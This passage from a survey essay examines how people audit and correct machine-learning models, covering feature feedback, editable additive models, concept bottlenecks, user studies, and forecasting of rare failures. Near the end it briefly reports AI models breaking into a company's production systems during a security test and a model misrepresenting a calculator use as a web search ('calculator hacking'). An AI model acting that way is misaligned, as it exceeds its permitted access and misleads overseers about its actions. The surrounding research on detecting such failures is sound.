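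The expert was also a program that knew every true label. It chose the rule with the most mistakes about 90% of the time. A further test simulated a less attentive expert by making this choice more random, and accuracy fell only slightly. But whichever rule it chose, the program always returned a genuine mistake if there was one, whereas real experts may overlook a bad rule or mistakenly "correct" a good one.

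The bias figures are harder still to interpret. In the table, bias is the F1 score on the cases shown minus the F1 score on all test cases, which reverses the definition, so positive values now mean that the model looks too good. A difference between two F1 scores cannot exceed 1, but some values for the altered data sets do, and the highest is 17.89. The flipped examples carried a weight of 25, which may have inflated the results, but the stated formula includes no such weight.

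The rule-guided method's low values mostly follow from its design. Its expert selects mistakes, so the F1 score on the selected cases is close to zero and the "bias" is close to minus the test score. For the grid data, the bias is −0.69 and the test score is 0.70. Taken literally, this bias would mean that the selected cases make a fairly good model look useless. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that, for their own method, a low value shows only that the rules help to find bad mistakes.

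Narrative bias is still a danger because it is a form of selection bias. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes an earlier prototype that used ten clusters instead of rules, and argues that a separate test set can't replace a summary. The paper is right that a test score doesn't show an expert where the mistakes are. But an expert needs a random test set as well as a summary, because the test set gives an unbiased estimate of how many mistakes there are, which a list of rules does not.

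Evidence from real people is limited. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system a shared physical activity by demonstrating it while talking. The system explained what it had learned in the same form, and they corrected it, usually only once. The learned programs became 17% more complete on average. Correctness rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant, although 18 of the 20 found corrections easy to make.

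### Explaining a correction with a feature

An expert can often say why a prediction is wrong, and a learner that can use the reason needs fewer corrections. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and gives living in water as the distinguishing feature. The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, so it is valid even though whales also live in water.

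The learner builds its model from these features. In one run with 101 animals, it started with a frog and the default answer "amphibian". It gave the same answer for a worm, and the teacher replied that a worm belongs to the class "other" because it has no backbone. The learner added the rule "no backbone means other". A termite then matched that rule, but the teacher replied that a termite is an insect because it has six legs. The learner narrowed the rule to "no backbone and not six legs".

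If the animals form *m* groups that single features can separate, the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. The proof counts the conditions in its rules:

- Each mistake adds exactly one condition, either to an existing rule or as the start of a new one.
- No group gets more than one rule, because a rule always fits every member of the group it was made for.
- No rule has more than *m* conditions. It starts with one, and each later condition shuts out at least one whole group with a different label.

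With at most *m* rules of at most *m* conditions each, the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. For ten groups, that limit is 100, and an unlucky order of animals can force at least 36. The limit doesn't depend on the number of available features, but it falls to *km* if the teacher reuses the same *k* features. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner makes at most one mistake with feature feedback, but has no finite limit on its mistakes if the teacher supplies only labels.

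The expert's corrections change the model directly here, because the list of rules is the model and not a surrogate that could differ from it. But the list can still mislead a reader. The run with 101 animals ended after 14 mistakes with eight rules, one of which was "not aquatic means insect". That rule works only because earlier rules have already classified the mammals, birds and land reptiles. A biologist who read it alone would want to correct it, and might make a correct model wrong. The teacher in this run was a program that picked a separating feature at random, and a person might have chosen features that led to more sensible rules.

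Later work allowed for teachers who make errors. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) gave the first limits on how many mistakes a learner makes with an imperfect teacher. These limits grew quadratically with the number of teacher errors, and *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) reduced the growth to linear.

### Penalizing a feature the expert rejects

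A neural network has no list of rules to extend, but the learner can change what training rewards. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the expert sees which features a prediction relied on and can reject some, for instance by telling the learner to ignore part of a scan, as *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) describes. A common way to use this feedback is to add a penalty to the training objective:

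$$\sum_i \text{loss}(f(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in \text{rejected}}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2.$$

The second sum measures how much the output would change if a rejected feature changed slightly, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes this sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity only at the training examples gives noisy results, so *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) applies the penalty throughout a small region around each example. The method reduced reliance on misleading features even when only 20% of the training examples had annotations.

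Penalties can also backfire. Suppose a patient's length of stay in hospital depends equally on frailty and lack of help at home, and neither is on the expert's list of approved features. In the training data, the ward number happens to equal the sum of the two. The model can then predict the length of stay perfectly by giving each real cause a weight of 1, by giving the ward a weight of 1, or by mixing the two. The result depends on the penalty:

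| Penalty | Weight of each real cause | Weight of the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Size of every unapproved weight | 0 | 1 |
| Square of every unapproved weight | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Square, with the ward counted 1,000 times | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The first two penalties favour the ward because they penalise one weight less than two. Only the third removes the ward, and it requires someone to name the ward as the problem. Even then, if the data also include the name of the consultant who runs the ward, the weight can move to that name.

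In experiments with artificial data, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025, *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*) found that every penalty worked when the misleading feature was related only to approved features. When the feature was related to real causes that nobody had named, the general penalties made the model rely on it more. A penalty that singled out the misleading feature still worked, but they had set its strength using an accurate estimate of how little that feature affected the outcome.

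The above applies to models that add up weighted features. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even in the easy case, possibly because later layers can amplify a weight that the penalty has shrunk. On a set of sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to remove the misleading clue also made the predictions worse. So even after an expert says not to use a feature, the retrained model may still use it.

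### Editing an additive model

An expert's edit is certain to take effect if the part of the model they read is also the part that makes the prediction, as it is in additive models. For a yes-or-no outcome, an additive model adds up the heights of its curves to get a score, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Raising one stretch of a curve by 0.5 changes the predictions only for cases in that stretch. A patient there with a predicted risk of 10% moves to 15.5%, and one at 50% moves to 62%.

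Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editor for such curves, called GAM Changer. A physician used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The data covered 26,564 patients. The physician replaced a peak at 96°F in the temperature curve with a straight line, because there is no physiological reason for the risk to be higher at 96°F than at 95°F. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

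After each change, the editor recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the edited stretch, or for a chosen group such as girls. It also lists other features that are unusual among the affected patients, and the user can undo any edit. Wang and colleagues contrast this with editing a black box based on an explanation, which is likely to have unknown effects. Even a linear regression is less convenient to edit, because changing a coefficient alters the prediction for almost everyone. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) makes this comparison for a model that finds storm features in satellite images.

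An expert can know exactly what an edit does to a model without knowing whether it helps. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited an additive model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The original model lowered its predicted risk where groundwater was very shallow, although waterlogged soil is more likely to slide. It had learned this from only 21 sites, two of which had slid. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the implausible parts of three features' curves and of the maps that show how pairs of those features interact.

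Accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. The edits corrected 56 of the original model's test predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. Most of the new errors were false alarms.

Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was sometimes right for the wrong reason. The data did not include soil type, so the model may have used shallow groundwater as a stand-in for soil that doesn't slide. In that case, the expert and the original curve can both be right, because shallow groundwater raises the risk for any given soil, but the Christchurch sites with shallow groundwater happened to be safer. The edits made the model's predictions for Christchurch worse. The edited model may do better in a city where this coincidence doesn't hold, but only data from another earthquake could confirm that.

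Experts can also add or remove whole curves. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes to train the most accurate additive model and then let an expert prune or extend it.

### Correcting concepts inside a network

*Concept bottleneck models* make image classifiers editable in some of the same ways. In a bird classifier, for example, one part of the network predicts named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and another part predicts the species from them. An expert can overwrite a wrong concept, and the network then recalculates the species. This *intervention* corrects one prediction but leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the same mistake can recur with the next photograph unless the system also stores the correction and trains on it.

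The list of concepts is rarely complete, and a network restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy. Many designs therefore let extra information through, either in a separate channel or hidden in the concept scores. Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test on photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 concepts. A network without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and one with a large extra channel identified 73.3%.

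Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose a network fails to detect red wings in shady photographs, and its extra channel registers the shade. During training, the second part of the network learns that "not red, in shade" indicates a red-winged species. An expert then correctly changes "not red" to "red". The combination "red, in shade" did not occur in training, so the network may predict the wrong species.

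Espinosa Zarlenga argues that suitable training can prevent this. During training, a program replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the network must still predict the right species. The network with 73.3% accuracy was trained this way, and it improved when a program corrected its concepts. It also relied on nearly the same concepts as the network without leakage. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

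But real experts correct only a few concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested partial corrections on the same bird photographs, using 50 concepts at a time. A program filled in the true concepts one by one, in 512 different orders. A network trained Espinosa Zarlenga's way did better once all 50 were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders its average loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

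Verghese and colleagues then penalized every training step in which adding one more true concept made the prediction worse. This cut the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was already small, at 0.0054 units of loss on average, so the 91.2% figure makes the problem look worse than it was. However, these are averages over many photographs, and the harm to a single prediction could be much greater.

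Another option is to reduce the leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes surplus information in the concept scores, and the model's accuracy rose steadily as a program corrected more groups of concepts. For an expert who has to rely on each correction, this steadiness may justify some loss of accuracy. But with a list as short as 22 concepts, removing all leakage would lower accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and the expert would do better to extend the list first.

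### Checking the model after a correction

After any of these corrections, someone has to check whether the intended behaviour changed and whether anything else did. Both checks need the model's own predictions on cases that played no part in the correction. A new summary can be misleading because trees extracted from the same model can differ from run to run, so a bad rule may disappear from the summary even though the model hasn't changed.

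How to test for the intended change depends on the correction:

- **After a counterexample**, the bank can draw new applicants who match the disputed rule and look at the network's decisions. If 300 random ones are all correct, the error rate for such applicants is below 1% with 95% confidence.
- **After a feature penalty**, the learner can vary the rejected feature and hold everything else fixed. Hong and colleagues fed in 100 random values and measured how much the output spread. A spread of zero rules out direct use of the feature but not the use of a substitute, such as the consultant's name. Finding that requires test data in which the misleading pattern no longer holds.
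- **After an edit to a curve**, the change in each score is known in advance, so the open question is whether the new predictions are more accurate. Only outcomes can settle that, preferably from a different place or period.
- **With a concept bottleneck**, a program can enter wrong concepts as well as right ones, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does. If wrong concepts barely lower the accuracy, the prediction is bypassing them. Good results from correct concepts are weaker evidence, because *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that a network can respond well to corrections and still leak.

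The learner can find an edit's side effects by running the old and new models on the same random cases and listing every prediction that changed. Overall accuracy is too coarse for this. In the earthquake study, accuracy fell by five percentage points, but the edits changed 165 of roughly 1,100 test predictions, or 15%. An expert could read that many one by one, and breaking them down by group would show whether they fall mostly on one kind of case.

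## How well people check models from samples and summaries

Every method so far depends on a person looking at a display and recognizing what is wrong. A study can measure whether people predict the model's output, notice its errors, correct it usefully, or trust it to the right degree. The INSIGHTS and user-model studies measured only prediction, and doing well at one of these tasks doesn't imply doing well at the others.

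A loan officer who knows that the bank's neural network refuses everyone earning under $30,000 can predict those refusals without knowing whether they are justified. Another officer may notice an unjustified refusal and propose a correction that makes the network worse elsewhere. A third may correctly believe that the network is right 90% of the time without knowing which decisions to overrule.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

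*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments from the same eight facts about each one. Four groups also saw a model's estimates, which were the same for every group. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and the weight it gave each fact was either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

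The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group. After ten practice apartments, each participant who was given a model worked through 12 more. For each apartment, they guessed the model's estimate, saw its actual estimate, and then gave their own. The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million, which was far too high.

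People who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted its estimates best. Their average error was $129,000 smaller than that of people who saw all eight weights, who did worse than people who saw no weights. Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them, and it didn't help them catch the mistake. People who saw two or eight weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw none, and those who saw two gave an average answer of $1.48 million.

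Three further experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at catching the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced all the apartments before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's estimate, and half saw a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

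Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout, and there may also have been *anchoring*, in which a number already on the screen pulls a person's judgement towards it. In the first two experiments, that number was the person's own guess at the model's estimate, so people who predicted the model well had an inflated price in front of them. Distraction is the better supported explanation, because nobody made such a guess in the fourth experiment and the difference still remained until a warning drew attention to the layout.

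The harm was smaller than the gain in prediction. The reported test statistics convert to an improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations in predicting the model and a loss of 0.2 to 0.4 in catching its mistake. The participants were also members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom regardless of what else the screen showed.

The comparison with the group that had no model is more worrying for snapshots, because every snapshot shows the expert the learner's answer. People with a model gave better estimates than people without one on ordinary apartments, but worse estimates on the other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the model's answer therefore made people less accurate where the model was badly wrong. Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query avoids this problem because people label random items without seeing the learner's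 guesses.

### The cost of longer rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how the form of a rule set affects the people who use it. They invented rules for choosing meals or medicines for aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or judged whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other inclusion criteria.

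| Change to the rule set | Extra time per question, medicines | Extra time per question, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, but extra lines did in only one. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions stayed inside the rules than when a concept was named and defined on a separate line, even though keeping them inside made the lines longer. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

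These timings suggest that the formula for trading fidelity against size could measure a surrogate's size better by counting each new concept as five or six lines. Otherwise, a designer who shortens a rule list by inventing concepts may make it slower to use.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who struggled with the practice questions. Hurried reviewers might make more mistakes instead of taking longer. The questions also tested only whether people could apply the rules. The experiment was designed to prevent them from judging whether the rules were right, which an expert looking for faults has to do.

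### Understanding a biased model and trusting it less

People who understand a flawed model should trust it less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested whether they do in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025). Most of the 818 participants had little or no experience of machine learning. The model in the study recommended whether to grant a loan, and on test data it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

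In the main study, 438 people each saw seven scenarios through one of six displays. One scenario paired a man and a woman who were alike in every listed feature except sex but received opposite decisions. The comprehension score counted correct answers about the decision, the most important feature, and the direction of each feature's effect. Participants also rated their trust and answered questions about whether the model was fair.

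| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each feature, with the probability of approval | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked arrows that add up to the output | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
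| Ceteris-paribus profiles | How the output changes as one feature varies | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule that nearly always gives the same decision | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People with higher comprehension tended to have less trust (correlation −0.28), and comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. Perceived bias explained most of this link. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. After controlling for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

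Kaufman and colleagues then ran three controlled experiments to check that the relationships were causal. The effects below are in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Giving the biased model a more complex display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

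The first two changes in trust were appropriate, because people trusted the biased model less when they understood it better, and they trusted the fairer model more. The third was inappropriate, because the model was as biased as before. A designer could exploit this to make a bad model look acceptable. A higher trust score is evidence that a display works only if the study also shows that trust falls when the model is bad.

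Trust here means what people reported, not whether they would act on the model's advice. Self-interest affected trust several times as much as any change to the display did. People who thought the model would lend to them, or would be right to refuse them, trusted it much more (*d* = 1.26).

### When experts correct the model

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) had 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees improve a model that predicts diabetes. All saw a dashboard with rules from a surrogate model, the main risk factors and a rating of the data's quality. Half then chose which variables and value ranges to keep in the training data, while the others selected from a list of automatic repairs. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly.

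Of the experts who edited the data by hand, 84% ended with a more accurate model than the original, compared with 67% of those who used the automatic repairs. On average, 71% of the manual attempts raised accuracy, compared with 51% of the automatic ones. Trust didn't change significantly in either group, and experts who achieved higher accuracy didn't trust the model significantly more.

The study can't show whether the explanations helped, because no group worked without the dashboard. Some of the gains may have come from trial and error, since participants could keep adjusting the data to raise a score. Some manual edits made the model worse, and Bhattacharya et al. recommend that users' coworkers approve changes and that users be able to reverse them.

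Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest one way explanations could make corrections worse. Their participants didn't retrain anything, but an expert's correction starts from a judgement of the right answer. If the display pulls that judgement towards the model's answer, the expert will correct too little or not at all. Some evidence also suggests that reactions to explanations are informative. In an experiment in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), annotators rated the reasons behind a model's predictions while they labelled data for it. Their ratings differed between correct and incorrect predictions, both early and late in training.

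Correcting a model can also distort a person's opinion of it. In the first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The detector's accuracy was 80% in all three rounds, but people's estimates of it fell between the first round and the last. Those who redrew boxes took a more negative view of how the detector had changed. According to the abstract, this kind of feedback lowered trust, but the difference was not significant in this experiment.

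In two further experiments, people adjusted the list of words that a program used to identify a text's subject, a more subjective task. This time participants thought the program had become more accurate, although it hadn't. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) cites a study in which some people expected a model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback. An expert's impression that the learner is improving is therefore poor evidence that it is. The share of random snapshots that need a correction is a more reliable guide.

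### Larger snapshots or smaller questions

The case for larger snapshots assumes that experts benefit from extra context, from choosing which error to fix, and from approving many answers at once. None of the experiments above varied snapshot size, so their evidence is indirect. Lage and colleagues' timings suggest that careful people can handle more material if they take longer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that extra detail can make people miss the one fact that matters.

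Dasgupta and Luby's claim that larger displays expose more errors is true as arithmetic, but it helps only if the expert sees those errors. A fairer comparison is

$$\text{errors caught per minute}=\frac{\Pr[\text{display contains an error}]\times\Pr[\text{expert catches it}]}{\text{minutes per display}}.$$

Suppose 1% of a hierarchy's triples are wrong, and a biologist can judge each one correctly in five seconds. The biologist would then find an average of 0.12 errors per minute. If 10% of six-species snapshots contain an error and each snapshot takes 40 seconds to check, the biologist would have to catch 80% of the errors to match that rate. Snapshots could still be worthwhile if the biologist caught a smaller share, provided the errors corrected were more important ones, but this too needs testing on people.

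Some recent tools break the work into smaller pieces. *DxHF* (2025) is an interface for comparing long answers from language models. People often miss things when they compare long texts, so it splits the answers into separate claims and highlights the differences. This is close to replacing a snapshot with its atomic questions.

Language models can also assist the checker directly. Vasu and Mangannavar measured only how well their question-answering system retrieved data, but *ExCritique* (2026) reports a study with people. Its interface helps practitioners judge explanations written by a model that processes images and text, and displays automatic scores for the explanations' quality. Sixteen practitioners used both the interface and a spreadsheet containing the same information. This comparison isolates the effect of interactive exploration but not that of the automatic scores, because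 both versions include them.

### A test for a new display

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a rule summary helps loan officers find faults in its network. A sound test could work as follows:

1. **Prepare two networks.** Someone who didn't design the display trains one sound network and one with eight planted faults, such as wrongly refusing self-employed applicants who want long loans. Honeycutt and colleagues planted errors in their text classifier by reversing the meaning of three words. The bank then checks the networks' own decisions to confirm that each fault is present.
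2. **Assign officers at random.** One group gets the summary along with a table of past applications and decisions. The control group gets only the table, with the same tools for sorting and searching.
3. **Limit the time.** Every officer has 30 minutes for each network, including the time needed to learn the display. The order of the networks is random.
4. **Record what they flag.** The bank counts both the faults they find and the sound behaviour they wrongly report. Otherwise an officer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.
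5. **Ask about prediction and trust afterwards.** Officers predict each network's decisions on new applications, estimate its error rate, and decide which of its decisions to overrule. If they made predictions first, their guesses might anchor their search for faults.
6. **Apply the corrections.** The bank retrains a copy of the faulty network with each officer's corrections and measures its errors on applications that played no other part in the test.

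Officers should also rate the decision separately from the reason given for it. A single rating would not distinguish an officer who rejects a refusal from one who accepts it but thinks the stated reason is wrong. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) collected separate ratings for a model that estimates the chance that a football shot will score, with five people rating each of 1,050 predictions and its explanation.

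With a fixed time limit, the results reflect the time people spend using the display. Without one, the control group might find 40% of the eight faults in 20 minutes and the summary group 60% in 40 minutes. The summary group would have found more faults but at a slower rate, 7.2 per hour against 9.6. If a language model assists the officers, some of its answers should also contain planted errors, since its users would have to catch errors in practice.

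The sample size depends on the smallest improvement that would justify using the display. If officers in the control group find a given fault with probability $p_1$ and those with the summary find it with probability $p_2$, the number needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To detect a rise from 40% to 60%, the bank needs 95 officers per group if each looks for one fault.

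Planting several faults reduces this number, but eight answers from one officer contain less information than single answers from eight officers, because some officers are better at finding faults. With *m* faults and a correlation of ρ between one officer's results on different faults, the bank can multiply *n* by

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}.$$

For eight faults and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 0.3.

| Improvement to detect | Officers per group, one fault each | Officers per group, eight faults each |
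|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 60% | 95 | 29 |
| From 40% to 50% | 385 | 116 |

Recruiting 35 officers per group instead of 29 would allow for one in six dropping out. The assumed 40% and the correlation should be estimated from a pilot study. Kaufman and colleagues used pilot data from 50 people to estimate that they needed 35 to 68 participants per display, and recruited 75.

A study planned around a large benefit can easily miss a small harm. With one case per person, a study would need about 440 people per group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the loss in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, and about 120 to detect the larger loss in their fourth. The choice of faults also matters. If all eight involve self-employed applicants, the test would reveal little about whether the summary exposes other faults, however many officers take part. The bank should therefore vary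 the faults and, if it can afford to, repeat the test with other networks.

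## Behaviour that samples and summaries miss

A loan officer can find planted faults within half an hour because the test's designers made them common enough to find. But a network's own faults may be so rare, or so concentrated in one group of applicants, that neither a sample nor a summary shows them.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an expert accepts *n* random snapshots in a row. If a share *e* of all snapshots contains an error, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper limit on *e* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

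$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 snapshots, the limit is 5.8%, so the model could still be wrong on about one snapshot in 17. Halving the limit takes about twice as many snapshots.

| Random samples, all accepted | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of missing a fault on 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 74.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 5.0% |

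A service that answers a million queries a day would show the fault in the last column 100 times a day. Some faults do harm even if they happen only once. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of the OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

An expert who spends ten seconds on each sample would need about 83 hours to read 30,000. A program can screen them first. If three samples have real faults, and the program flags all three along with one in every 1,000 clean samples, the expert has to read only about 33. But the expert won't see any faulty sample that the program fails to flag.

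The limit also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert notices only 80% of the faulty snapshots, the limit after 50 acceptances in a row is 7.3% instead of 5.8%.

The formula fails if someone chose the samples rather than drew them at random. Suppose the bank's network gets 30% of self-employed applicants wrong and everyone else right. If a fifth of applicants are self-employed, the error rate is 6%, and a random sample of 50 applications would contain no errors only 4.5% of the time. But if the bank displays 50 typical applications and all of them come from salaried people, the display will show no errors, and neither would a display of 5,000 such applications. Narrative bias arises in the same way, so anyone who reports a sample without errors should say how they drew it.

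### Forecasting faults that no sample contains

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. It can reveal a risk before any harmful answer has appeared. They forecast the risk as follows:

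1. They estimate the elicitation probability of each of several hundred test queries, either by asking the query many times or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. They take the ten highest values.
3. They fit a curve to these ten and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The curve is

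$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* come from the fit. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 might reach a probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 might reach one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in *n* then cuts $-\ln Q$ by a third. The forecast is that one query in 10,000 will reach 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach 1.7%. Yet a test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly look clean.

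Rare harmful answers also become likely over enough queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on those with the highest probabilities.

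The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. The experiments extended forecasts to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) directly measured how often new models misbehaved. They took a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another language model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compared the rates in the replacements with those in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

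The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked.

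Direct measurement also has the limits shown in the table. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### A good average can hide a badly described group

Surrogates have a similar problem with small groups. In this example, a tree agrees with the bank's network on 97% of applications:

| Applicants | Applications | Tree agrees with network | Fidelity |
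|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,500 | 100% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

When a program fits a small tree for overall agreement, using one of the tree's few questions on 5% of applicants can improve that agreement only slightly. The resulting tree is a poor guide to how the network treats the self-employed, and only the breakdown by group shows this.

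Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps by subtracting the fidelity of the worst-described group from the overall fidelity. By this measure, the gap in the table is 57 percentage points. They fitted small trees and additive models to two kinds of classifier on four data sets. The largest gaps were for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The additive model's fidelity was 13.5 points lower for one racial group than overall, and the tree's largest gap was 11.5 points. On the other three data sets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, no gap exceeded 1.5 points. Because gaps vary this much, the bank has to measure its own.

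Fitting the tree to equally many examples from each group did not reliably narrow the gaps. The worst-described group was not always the smallest, so an auditor who checks only the smallest groups may miss it.

Even a surrogate with equal fidelity in every group can misrepresent the gap between their approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate changes the gap between two groups by the difference between its average errors on them, where an extra approval counts as +1 and an extra refusal as −1. Suppose the network approves 60% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones. The tree copies it except that it refuses a further 10% of all salaried applicants and approves a further 10% of all self-employed ones. Its fidelity is 90% in both groups, but it approves 50% of each, so the summary doesn't show the network's 20-point gap. An auditor should therefore report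 the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. If a tree agrees with the network on 45 of 50 applicants, its estimated fidelity is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points.

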